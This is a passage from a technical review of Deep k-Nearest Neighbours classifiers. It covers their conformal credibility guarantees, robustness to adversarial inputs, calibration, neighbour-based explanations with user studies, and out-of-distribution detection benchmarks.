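The new input's score is extreme exactly when p_y is at most ε, so

Pr[p_y ≤ ε] ≤ ε.

With 20 calibration examples and one new input, there are 21 scores. For ε = 0.10, ε(n + 1) is 2.1, so at most two scores can be extreme. The probability that the new input has one of them is at most 2/21, or about 9.5%.

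A system in use does not know the true label, so it cannot compute p_y. But credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, and can never be lower than the p-value of the true one. Whenever credibility is at most ε, p_y must be too:

Pr[credibility ≤ ε] ≤ Pr[p_y ≤ ε] ≤ ε.

This is the bound on the false alarm rate, which Gammerman and Vovk also state.

The two probabilities in the first inequality differ by the share of ordinary inputs for which the true label has a p-value of at most ε but some wrong label has one above ε. The DkNN misclassifies these inputs without flagging them. A false alarm rate well below ε can therefore be a bad sign, if it is low because the DkNN often finds good support for wrong labels.

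Most work on conformal prediction states the same theorem in terms of prediction sets. The prediction set at level ε contains every label with a p-value above ε, and it includes the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Gammerman and Vovk give the example of a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. Dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis, had a p-value of 80.56%, cholecystitis 5.72% and non-specific pain 2.83%. At ε = 10%, the prediction set contains only dyspepsia. At 5% it also contains cholecystitis, and at 1% it contains five diagnoses. The prediction set is empty exactly when credibility is at most ε, which Gammerman and Vovk describe as a warning that the input is unusual.

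### How closely the DkNN follows the theorem

The proof works only if the same rule produces all the scores. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, a score may depend on the example itself, the training set, and the calibration examples and new input pooled without regard to order. The DkNN's count of disagreeing neighbours meets this condition because it uses only the example, the trained network and the stored training data.

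Tuning k on the calibration set would break the guarantee. If a user tries several values of k and keeps the one for which the calibration examples' neighbours best agree with their true labels, that k will suit those examples in particular. New inputs will then tend to look slightly stranger by comparison, and the false alarm rate can exceed ε. If the user tries m values, the rate is still at most mε, since a false alarm requires a p-value of at most ε for at least one of them. With hundreds of calibration examples and only k to choose, the actual increase is probably far smaller. Papernot and McDaniel's grid search set both k and the size of the calibration set. To keep the full guarantee, such a search has to use other data.

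Their formula leaves the new input out of the count, so its p-values are also slightly too low. The difference is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1/751 with 750 calibration examples. A system that rejects inputs with a credibility of at most 0.10 can therefore have a false alarm rate of up to 76/751, or 10.1%. With only 20 calibration examples, the limit would be 3/21, or 14.3%. Including the new input in the count restores the exact bound.

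Ties have the opposite effect and lower the false alarm rate below the bound. In the small DkNN of the previous section, no input can have a credibility between 0.40 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.50 therefore rejects the same inputs as a threshold of 0.40, although the bound is higher at 0.50.

Gammerman and Vovk describe a version that counts all the higher scores but only a random fraction of the tied ones, which makes the error rate of the prediction sets exactly ε. In the small DkNN, an input whose neighbours all agree would then get a credibility anywhere between 0.57 and 1, so the same image could pass a check on one run and fail it on the next.

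### What a limit on false alarms leaves open

Suppose a program ignores the input and uses a random number as its nonconformity score. The scores are exchangeable, so the theorem applies, and with ε = 0.05 the program flags about 5% of inputs, whether they are ordinary or adversarial. The theorem guarantees what Gammerman and Vovk call validity, which they distinguish from efficiency, or how informative the predictions are. In a DkNN, efficiency has to come from the network and the neighbour count.

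The bound also holds only on average over all ordinary inputs. With ten equally common digits, a DkNN could reject half of all 8s and none of the other digits and still have a false alarm rate of 5%. The scio library can calibrate each class separately, which would give every class its own guarantee but requires many more calibration examples. The 850 calibration examples for GTSRB would leave about 20 for each of the 43 traffic signs. If the count includes the new input, no p-value could be lower than about 0.05, so a lower threshold would never reject anything.

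The calibration set itself is a matter of luck too. The theorem averages over all the sets that someone might have drawn, but a user has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain how much this matters. For a given calibration set, the false alarm rate at threshold ε is a random quantity with a known distribution, provided that no scores tie:

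false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋

For 750 calibration examples and ε = 0.10, this distribution has a mean of 10.0% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 8% and 12%. With 20 examples, about one set in 14 gives a rate above 20%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on SVHN, which comes with more than 530,000 extra images. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measured the rate for each set on the remaining images. The measured rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

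A user who wants a guarantee for the actual calibration set can lower the threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 750 calibration examples, the threshold must be just under 0.09 to keep the false alarm rate below 10% with 90% probability.

The theorem also does not make credibility the probability that a prediction is right. If a classifier is always right and its scores never tie, its credibility is always the p-value of the true label, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary inputs. Its average credibility is therefore about 0.5, while its accuracy is 100%. Papernot and McDaniel nonetheless use a match between credibility and accuracy as one standard for judging credibility.

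Conformal confidence relates more directly to errors. If a prediction is wrong, the true label's p-value can be no higher than the second-largest p-value. The probability that a prediction is wrong and also has a conformal confidence of at least 1 − ε is therefore at most ε. This does not mean that a prediction with 95% conformal confidence has a 95% chance of being right. Nearly every DkNN prediction has high conformal confidence, so in practice this bound does little more than limit the overall error rate on ordinary data.

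The chance that a flagged input is adversarial also depends on how common such inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial and a threshold of 0.05 catches 80 of them. The threshold can also flag up to 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, in which case only about 14% of the flagged inputs are adversarial.

### Is the estimate "statistically well-founded"?

Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, including Papernot, introduced *p-DkNN* (2022), a successor method that tests each layer separately. They write that the DkNN's uncertainty estimation is "not statistically well-founded". They do not argue the point in detail, but they say that their method computes "proper p-values" and that earlier approaches evaluated the probability of a class on the assumption that it was correct.

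The criticism is partly right. The 2018 formula does not give strictly valid p-values, since the true label can have a p-value of 0 with probability up to 1/751. Papernot and McDaniel also misread the second-largest p-value as the probability that another label is correct. The first error is tiny and easy to fix, and the second does not affect how the p-values are computed.

Credibility has a statistical basis: it is a probability computed on the assumption that a label is correct, as in any test of that label, and the bound on false alarms follows from this. Few methods for detecting unusual inputs offer a guarantee that needs so few assumptions.

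The disagreement is about which error to control. The DkNN assumes that an input is ordinary and rejects it only if there is evidence against this. Dziedzic and colleagues want a classifier that abstains unless there is positive evidence for accepting the input, because they consider it worse to accept a bad input than to reject a good one. That preference is reasonable for a medical system, but the DkNN's guarantee does not limit how often the classifier accepts bad inputs.

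It is hard to guarantee a low rate of accepted bad inputs without knowing what they will look like. The tests in p-DkNN check whether an input is significantly closer to one class than to others. An input far from all the data can pass them, so Dziedzic and colleagues add a separate limit on distance. A stringent version of p-DkNN can also reject 10% of ordinary MNIST digits, and they loosened the tests because such losses might be prohibitive. With a DkNN, the user sets a limit in advance on the share of ordinary inputs it rejects.

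### Guarantees for attacked inputs

An attacker chooses the altered input to produce an error, so that input is not exchangeable with the calibration examples. The guarantee therefore does not cover it, and its credibility may be low or high. The bound still holds for the ordinary inputs that arrive alongside it. The guarantee also does not cover inputs affected by a harmless change, such as a new camera. If all images become slightly darker, the false alarm rate can rise far above ε even though the network still classifies most of them correctly.

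Robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to attacks of limited size. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard prediction sets lose their guarantee against attacks of limited L2 norm, and they proposed a remedy. A robust prediction set must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − ε even after an attacker has moved the input by any distance up to r.

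The usual construction replaces each nonconformity score with the lowest value it could have had before the attack. Suppose an ordinary prediction set includes labels with scores up to 0.6, and an attack of size r can change a score by at most 0.2. If the true label scored 0.55 on the clean image, the attacker can raise its score to 0.75 and remove the label from the set. The robust method subtracts 0.2 from the observed score and keeps the label. It must also keep every wrong label with an observed score up to 0.8, so the sets grow.

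The main difficulty is finding out how much a score can change. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks constrained so that the output never moves further than the input does, which limits the change in the score to r times a known constant. Other methods use randomised smoothing, which makes the score change gradually by averaging it over many noisy copies of the input. This can require a thousand or more runs of the network per input, although *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a version that needs only one noisy copy.

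Massena and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with ε = 0.1 and attacks limited to an L2 size of 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of that size could change one colour value of one pixel by about five of its 255 steps. Even so, the average prediction set contained 111 labels. A competing smoothing-based method returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

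Massena and colleagues also found an error in earlier attempts to calculate how far the coverage of ordinary prediction sets can fall under attack. Gendler and colleagues had made a subtle mistake that amounted to overfitting, and a 2024 paper repeated it. Massena and colleagues corrected it by computing the bound on a set of examples separate from the calibration set. Tuning k on the calibration data is a related mistake, because it also uses the same examples twice.

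An attacker may be able to make prediction sets less informative by enlarging them, without excluding the true label. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that makes the sets as large as possible and doesn't require knowledge of the defender's ε. They then trained networks against this attack to keep the sets smaller.

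These methods would be hard to add to a DkNN. The approach of Massena and colleagues needs a specially constrained network and a score that changes continuously. A DkNN's score depends on a neighbour count, which changes in whole steps, and a small change to the input can replace many neighbours at once. Smoothing could in principle handle such a score, but most versions would require a neighbour search at every layer for each noisy copy of the input.

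Robust conformal prediction also conflicts with the DkNN's aim of flagging attacks through low credibility. A robust prediction set must usually contain the true label of an attacked input, so it can rarely be empty. Credibility computed from the adjusted scores would therefore be low for at most a share ε of the attacks within the limit r. A guarantee on the share of attacks flagged would need a different theorem, with assumptions about what attackers do.

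### Conformal tests for out-of-distribution inputs

For out-of-distribution inputs, rejection is the right outcome, so conformal p-values fit the task better. Novello and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test of the hypothesis that an input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. Any detection score can serve as the nonconformity score, including one that uses no label, such as the distance to the nearest training example in some layer. With a label-free score, each input has only one p-value, so strong support for a wrong label cannot make a strange input look normal, as it can in a DkNN. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that in practice the user benefits from choosing a tolerable false alarm rate before deployment, whereas the rate for an ordinary score threshold is typically unclear until the system is running.

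Novello and colleagues also built conformal prediction sets from several out-of-distribution scores, and found that distance-based scores were good alternatives to the usual softmax-based ones. This suggests that a DkNN could use the distances to its neighbours, instead of only counting them, and still keep its guarantee.

When a system checks many inputs at once, the share of alarms that are false may matter more than the share of ordinary inputs rejected. Bates and colleagues showed that conformal p-values based on any score can control the expected share of alarms that are false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes this result, then derives upper bounds on the share itself. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) also addresses large batches of inputs and still relies on exchangeability.

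Conformal methods can respond to an unfamiliar input in different ways. Akhavan Attar and colleagues rescale the nonconformity scores using the size of the network's logits, so that more labels enter the prediction set when the network's uncertainty is high. For a brain scan given to a network trained on ImageNet, their method returns a much larger set than usual. A DkNN that works as intended would instead return an empty set, because no label would have much support. Both responses are compatible with the theorem, which covers only inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data.

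## Accuracy, calibration and explanations on ordinary data

Replacing a network's last step with a neighbour vote barely changes its accuracy on ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel compared the two classifiers on the test images not set aside for calibration.

| Dataset | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.4% | 93.6% |

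They used MNIST mainly to check that their program worked. SVHN is harder because its digits vary in colour and lighting.

These differences are small. On 9,250 MNIST images, 0.1 percentage points is about nine images. Sitawarin and Wagner found a slightly larger drop in accuracy when they rebuilt the MNIST version, from 99.24% for the network to 98.83% for the DkNN. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the raw pixels reached only 95.74%, so the trained representations help.

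A neighbour vote can also come close to a network's accuracy on harder tasks. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested a ResNet on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network classified 76.13% of images correctly, and a vote among the 20 nearest training images in its last hidden layer got 74.77% right. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 85.83% and 85.46%. But the vote depends heavily on what the network has learned. Finding the bird neighbours with a network trained only on ImageNet reduced the vote's accuracy to 54.72%. These votes used a single layer, so they do not show how a full DkNN would perform.

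### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows how closely a score matches accuracy. It sorts predictions into bins by score and draws a bar for the accuracy in each bin:

bin(a, b) = correct predictions with scores from a to b / all predictions with scores from a to b

If 200 predictions have scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and 170 of them are correct, the bar for that bin is 0.85 high. Papernot and McDaniel treated a diagonal as ideal, with each bar as high as the midpoint of its bin. They also plotted how many predictions fell into each bin.

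Softmax confidence came closer to the diagonal than credibility did. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge this, but argue that the comparison should also consider the number of predictions in each bin. Softmax confidence was almost always above 0.8, while credibility scores were spread over the whole range, especially on SVHN. They attribute the spread on SVHN to its larger number of difficult images, and expect it to be useful when inputs are unfamiliar or adversarial.

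Credibility is a p-value and need not match accuracy, so the diagonal of a reliability diagram is the wrong standard for it. If all the bars were on the diagonal, the average credibility would roughly equal the overall accuracy. For a DkNN on MNIST that would be about 0.99, but Sitawarin and Wagner measured an average of 0.66.

The mismatch between credibility and accuracy is largest for predictions with low credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every prediction with a credibility below 0.1, accuracy on clean images fell from 98.83% to 91.15%, a loss of about 710 correct predictions. The DkNN had made 108 errors in total, so at least 87% of the rejected predictions were correct, compared with the roughly 5% expected if credibility matched accuracy.

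Low credibility may still indicate an error. If all 108 errors were among the rejected predictions, 13% of those predictions were wrong, compared with 1.2% of all predictions.

A useful score is lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. A wide spread of scores is not an advantage in itself, because a network that is right 99% of the time should have a softmax confidence near 0.99 on most images. A more direct test of the scores would reject the same share of images by each one, for instance the lowest 5%, and compare the number of errors that remain. Papernot and McDaniel do not report such a comparison for ordinary images.

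### Why so many images have a credibility near 1

Sitawarin and Wagner found that about 55% of clean MNIST images had a credibility between 0.9 and 1. Without ties, the share would be about 10%, because credibility ranks an image against calibration examples from the same source.

This is probably because many images have 300 neighbours that all share one label, which gives the images a nonconformity score of 0 and a credibility of exactly 1.

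Suppose that 55% of the calibration examples also score 0. An image with a single dissenting neighbour can then have a credibility of at most 0.45, because only 45% of the calibration scores are 1 or higher. If the remaining images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, the average credibility is

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.225 ≈ 0.65,

which is close to the measured 0.66.

The high scores therefore depend partly on using ≥ rather than > in the formula. With >, the images with unanimous neighbours would have a credibility of 0.45 instead of 1, and the average would fall to about 0.35.

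The wider spread on SVHN may also be due to fewer ties. Difficult images make unanimous neighbours rarer, so fewer images have a credibility of 1. Difficult images do not lower credibility across a whole dataset, because the calibration set contains them in the same proportion.

For the same reason, a threshold of 0.1 should not reject many more ordinary images on SVHN than on MNIST. The conformal guarantee limits the average false alarm rate to about 10% on any dataset, and the threshold already rejected between 7.7% and 8.8% of images on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner, however, expected thresholds to be less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, where more ordinary images have low credibility.

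### Finding mislabelled images

Some of the DkNN's apparent errors are labelling mistakes in the dataset. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where the DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the recorded label. The images they found included a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house-number 5 labelled as a 1.

Other images were ambiguous. One MNIST digit looked like a 5 that the writer had corrected to a 0. Two SVHN images were labelled with a partly visible digit at the left edge instead of the one in the centre. The same search found no mislabelled traffic signs in GTSRB.

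The search works because a test image's label does not affect which neighbours are found. If a 4 is mislabelled as a 9, its nearest training images will still mostly be correctly labelled 4s. The method is less suited to finding a systematic mistake that also affects the training set, because the neighbours would then have the same wrong labels.

Papernot and McDaniel show only some of the images that the search returned, and do not report how many it returned or what share were mislabelled. They also do not compare the results with those of a simpler search for images where the network gives high softmax confidence to a label other than the one in the dataset. The examples show that credibility can help a person find labelling errors, but not that it does so better than softmax confidence.

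The calibration set comes from the test data, so it can also contain mislabelled images. A 4 labelled as a 9 might have a nonconformity score close to 300. With 750 calibration examples, one such score would raise the p-value of nearly every other input by 1/750, which is harmless unless such mistakes are common.

### The football and the basketball

Papernot and McDaniel used a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium to show how neighbours can explain a prediction. Stock and Cissé had found that a ResNet trained on ImageNet classified the photograph as "basketball", and presented this as a case of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten training images in the basketball class closest to the photograph in the network's last hidden layer.

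All ten images showed basketball players, seven black and three white. In many, the ball was in the air near the top of the picture and similar in colour to the football. The players' white clothing and the position of their arms also often matched the photograph. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket". The ten nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players, usually dressed in white on a green lawn with one hand raised.

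They concluded that the ball probably contributed to the first prediction, and that this did not rule out an effect of skin colour. The best evidence for the ball's role is that the prediction changed when the ball was cropped out. That test does not require any neighbours, although they may suggest what to remove. It is imperfect because cropping also changes the framing of the picture.

The neighbours themselves are weaker evidence. They resemble the photograph in several ways, and the list doesn't show which resemblance affected the network's output. The ratio of seven to three is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the basketball images show black players. If the share is 70%, ten images picked at random would probably have a similar ratio. To test for an effect of skin colour, a researcher would have to change it while keeping the ball, clothes and background fixed.

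The search also covered only the predicted class, so it could return only basketball images, even if they fitted poorly. A DkNN searches all classes, so neighbours with other labels can show that a prediction has little support.

### Do neighbours help people notice errors?

Papernot and McDaniel did not test their explanations on users. Other researchers have since asked people to judge a classifier's predictions with and without seeing the nearest neighbours, and the results are mixed.

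In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants saw an image, a network's label for it and the softmax confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. A third of the test images were adversarial. The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues used a similar task with ordinary images and up to five neighbours.

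In *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would recognise an image as being about baseball. Some saw the image's four nearest neighbours, which could belong to either class.

| Study | Images | Correct judgements without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet | 72.4% | 76.1% |
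| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | Dog breeds | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022 | Bird species | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Glasgow and colleagues | Baseball or not | 64.0% | 71.5% |

The loss on dog breeds came from the adversarial images. The neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, which made the wrong label look plausible. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people who saw neighbours did better than any other group.

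On bird images, people who saw neighbours rejected only 33% of the network's wrong predictions, compared with 41% for people who saw none. The first group did worse even though their screen also showed what share of the 20 nearest images supported the label. The two groups judged different images and different classifiers, so the neighbours may not account for the whole gap.

The gain in the baseball experiment is smaller than it looks, because participants who saw neighbours scored 71.5% in the final round and would have scored 70% by always trusting the classifier, which was right on 14 of the 20 images in each round. Their accuracy at labelling the images themselves also fell, from 98.9% before they saw any neighbours to about 93% afterwards.

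Showing people the nearest training examples can make a classifier's errors look more acceptable, even when they know the subject well. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with 349 people, who saw handwritten digits with a network's label and either the three nearest training images or three unrelated digits. They rated how correct each label was from 1 to 5. The nearest images raised the average rating of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and had a similar effect in the second. Ratings of correct labels hardly changed.

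Part of the problem is that neighbours from the predicted class can only support the prediction. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, instead showed people one neighbour from each of the five classes the classifier ranked most probable. In a test with 60 people and bird photographs, participants with this display rejected 49% of wrong predictions, up from 22%. They also accepted fewer correct ones, 80% instead of 91%, but their overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%. A DkNN could offer a similar choice, because the neighbours it retrieves can already include some from other classes.

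Another approach is to show typical members of the predicted class, so that a badly fitting input stands out. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 people and digits in the Kannada script of southern India, chosen to be unfamiliar to the participants. People judged 70% of predictions correctly with typical examples and 65% with ordinary nearest neighbours, and were about three seconds faster per image with typical examples. The experiment had no group without examples, so it does not show whether ordinary neighbours helped at all.

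## Out-of-distribution inputs

An image from a class that was not in the training data should get low credibility, because the training data contain nothing like it. In the 2018 tests, credibility on such images was low on average. Later comparisons at equal false alarm rates gave mixed results, and many newer detectors measure the distance to the neighbours instead of counting their labels.

### Average scores in 2018

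Papernot and McDaniel tested their MNIST network on NotMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in computer fonts, in the same format as the MNIST digits. They tested their SVHN network on images from CIFAR-10. They also rotated every test digit and house number by 45 degrees, because networks classify rotated images poorly unless their training data included some.

| Network | Input | Average credibility | Average softmax confidence |
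|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | Objects (CIFAR-10) | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

In its list of contributions, the paper reports credibility "below 10%" on out-of-distribution inputs, compared with 20% to 50% for the network. This is true of the MNIST results, but both SVHN figures are higher.

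Papernot and McDaniel concluded that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. Comparing the averages doesn't establish which score detects these inputs better, because the two scores use different scales. With ten classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10%, while credibility can be 0. Credibility is also much lower than softmax confidence on ordinary images. Dziedzic and colleagues, who reused the 2018 network designs, measured an average credibility of 66% on MNIST digits and 45% on house numbers, compared with 99% and 92% for softmax confidence. Squaring every softmax confidence would lower its average on letters, but it would not change the order of the images, so an adjusted threshold would flag the same ones.

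Detection depends on how much the scores of ordinary and foreign images overlap. If every digit scored 0.99 and every letter 0.90, a threshold of 0.95 would separate them perfectly, despite the letters' high average. If 94% of the letters scored 0 and the rest scored 1, their average would be only 0.06, but no threshold could catch the remaining 6% without also rejecting every digit.

This problem arises with real scores too. When Dziedzic and colleagues gave an MNIST network images of clothing, the DkNN's average credibility was 5% and the average softmax confidence was 61%. Despite its much better average, the DkNN accepted 30% of the clothing images, compared with 7% for softmax confidence, when both thresholds were set to accept 96% of ordinary digits.

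The averages also varied between experiments. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, softmax confidence averaged 31% and credibility 9% in the 2018 experiment, while in the 2022 experiment they averaged 84% and 17%.

### Accepting the same share of ordinary images

To make the comparison fairer, Dziedzic and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each method so that all methods accepted about the same share of ordinary test images. They then counted how many out-of-distribution images also passed. On MNIST, accepting 95.6% of the digits required a threshold of 0.974 for softmax confidence and 0.05 for credibility. The acceptance rate for ordinary test images was about 91% on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing, and about 90% on SVHN and GTSRB.

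The p-DkNN paper tested each network with two out-of-distribution datasets. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution images that were accepted, so lower is better. The last column is for the paper's own method, p-DkNN.

| Network | Foreign images | Softmax confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
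| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

The DkNN did much better than softmax confidence on FashionMNIST and SVHN, and worse on MNIST and GTSRB. Averaged over the eight rows, it accepted 33% of foreign images, compared with 40% for softmax confidence and 28% for p-DkNN. Its results also varied less, from 24% at best to 44% at worst, while those for softmax confidence ranged from 7% to 77%. This might matter to someone who does not know how well softmax confidence will work on a new task.

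On SVHN, the DkNN accepted 89.2% of ordinary images and softmax confidence accepted 90.0%. This difference gave the DkNN a slight advantage, but it is far too small to explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

The credibility scores appear to be poorly calibrated on GTSRB. A threshold of 0.04 rejected 10% of ordinary traffic signs, although the conformal bound allows only slightly more than 4% on average. If the calibration set had several hundred examples, chance variation in the set is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The calibration examples probably fitted the training data better than the test images did, in which case the calibration and test examples were not exchangeable. This does not undermine the comparison, because Dziedzic and colleagues matched measured acceptance rates. But a user who chose the threshold from the bound alone would have had more than twice as many false alarms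 as expected.

### Rotated images

Rotated images keep their labels, so accepting one does no harm if the classifier classifies it correctly. The share of rotated images accepted therefore doesn't measure harm by itself. Multiplying it by the error rate among accepted images gives the share of all rotated images that the classifier accepted and misclassified.

| Network | Accepted, softmax confidence | Accepted, DkNN | Accepted and wrong, softmax confidence | Accepted and wrong, DkNN |
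|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 39.9% | 43.9% | 7% | 9% |
| FashionMNIST | 67.5% | 25.1% | 58% | 16% |
| SVHN | 53.5% | 16.5% | 35% | 11% |
| GTSRB | 55.6% | 57.2% | 46% | 46% |

The DkNN was again much better on FashionMNIST and SVHN. On MNIST, each method correctly classified about four fifths of the images it accepted, so accepting them did little harm. On GTSRB, both methods accepted more than half of the rotated signs and misclassified about four fifths of those.

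The DkNN's advantage on SVHN is also clearer here than in the 2018 averages, where rotated house numbers had the highest credibility of the four.

### Points far from all the training data

Dziedzic and colleagues also ran a test in two dimensions, where it is possible to see which kinds of unfamiliar input a method misses. They drew 1,000 training points from each of three round clusters, centred at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They trained a small network to tell the clusters apart, and it reached 98.8% accuracy. They set each method's threshold to accept 96.5% of new points from the same clusters, and then tried three other groups of points:

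- Far points, centred at (23, 3), ten units beyond the nearest cluster centre.
- Gap points, packed tightly around (8, 3), which is exactly five units from all three cluster centres.
- Border points, centred at (4, 5), midway between two clusters. Some of these look ordinary and others ambiguous, so Dziedzic and colleagues considered an acceptance rate of 50% ideal.

| Method | Far points accepted | Gap points accepted | Border points accepted |
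|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| DkNN | 100% | 99.9% | 75.1% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Trust score | 4% | 0.5% | 53.3% |
| p-DkNN | 0% | 0% | 49.8% |

The far points lie beyond the cluster at (13, 3), so all their neighbours come from that cluster and their credibility is 1. Softmax confidence fails on the same points, as expected from the theorem of Hein and colleagues. The method of Raghuram and colleagues also fails on them. It tests each layer separately, but each test checks whether the neighbours' class counts are unusual, and it is normal for all the neighbours to belong to one class.

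p-DkNN rejected all the far points, but not because of its statistical tests. Every rejection came from its separate distance rule. For the gap points, the tests accounted for 53% of the rejections and the distance rule for 47%. Dziedzic and colleagues left this rule out when they compared the methods on images, so the earlier table does not show whether it would help there.

The DkNN's failure on the gap points is harder to explain, since a point equally far from three clusters might be expected to have neighbours with mixed labels. But the DkNN searches for neighbours in the network's representations, and the network may have moved these points towards one cluster. The threshold was also lenient. It rejected only the 3.5% of ordinary points with the least support, so a point could pass even if a considerable minority of its neighbours had labels other than the predicted one.

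The Gaussian test shows a weakness of counting labels, but not how often it occurs with images. In a network trained on images, representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a foreign image can have features of several classes. Its neighbours then have different labels, and the DkNN can detect it. This may be why the DkNN rejected more than half of the foreign images in every row of the earlier comparison. The accepted images had neighbours with mostly the same label, but the published acceptance rates do not show whether those neighbours were close or far away.

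### The trust score

The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class, after removing outlying training examples from each class. This ratio is the inverse of the one Shafer and Vovk suggested as a nonconformity score. A high trust score means that the input is much closer to the predicted class than to any other.

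An ordinary point in the Gaussian test is usually a small fraction of a unit from the nearest example of its own class and several units from the other classes, so its trust score is far above 10. A point at (23, 3) is about 7 units from the nearest example of one class and about 15 from another. Its score is only about 2, so a threshold can reject it even though all its neighbours share a label.

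The trust score's success on the Gaussian test did not carry over to images. Dziedzic and colleagues compared several detectors on foreign images using networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their p-DkNN beat the trust score on all three. The DkNN also beat it on SVHN, where it performed about as well as p-DkNN, and on CIFAR-10, where it performed slightly better than p-DkNN. Distance is therefore not necessarily better than a label count. Because the trust score measures only relative distance, a foreign image can still get an ordinary score if it is fairly far from the predicted class but very far from every other class.

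### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a detector that ignores labels and uses only the network's last hidden layer.

1. Scale the representation of every training image to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the new input's representation z to length 1 and find the k-th nearest stored representation, z₍ₖ₎.
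3. Flag the input if the distance rₖ = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ is above a threshold. The threshold is usually the value that lets 95% of ordinary images through, so choosing it requires no foreign images.

The distance works because it indicates how dense the training data are around the input. If k of n training points lie within a distance rₖ, the density there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of a ball of radius rₖ. In the Gaussian test, the distance to the 50th-nearest training point is about 0.3 units from the centre of a cluster and about 8.4 units from the point (23, 3). The DkNN's count would be perfect in both cases, but the distances differ by a factor of nearly 30.

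Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as the best possible rule based on the estimated density, provided that foreign inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ordinary data are rare. This assumption fails when the network places foreign images among its training examples, as it did with the dogs and cats of Li and colleagues. The distance is then small, and the detector misses them.

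On ImageNet, the share of foreign images accepted rose by 61 percentage points when the vectors were not scaled to length 1. Representations of ordinary images tend to be longer than those of foreign ones, so without scaling, ordinary images can be far from one another just because their vectors are long. The DkNN avoids this problem by using cosine similarity.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 50 on five foreign datasets. When it accepted 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted an average of 29% of foreign images, compared with 58% for softmax confidence and 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction. This method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, but Sun and colleagues found with a statistical test that the representations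 do not have this shape.

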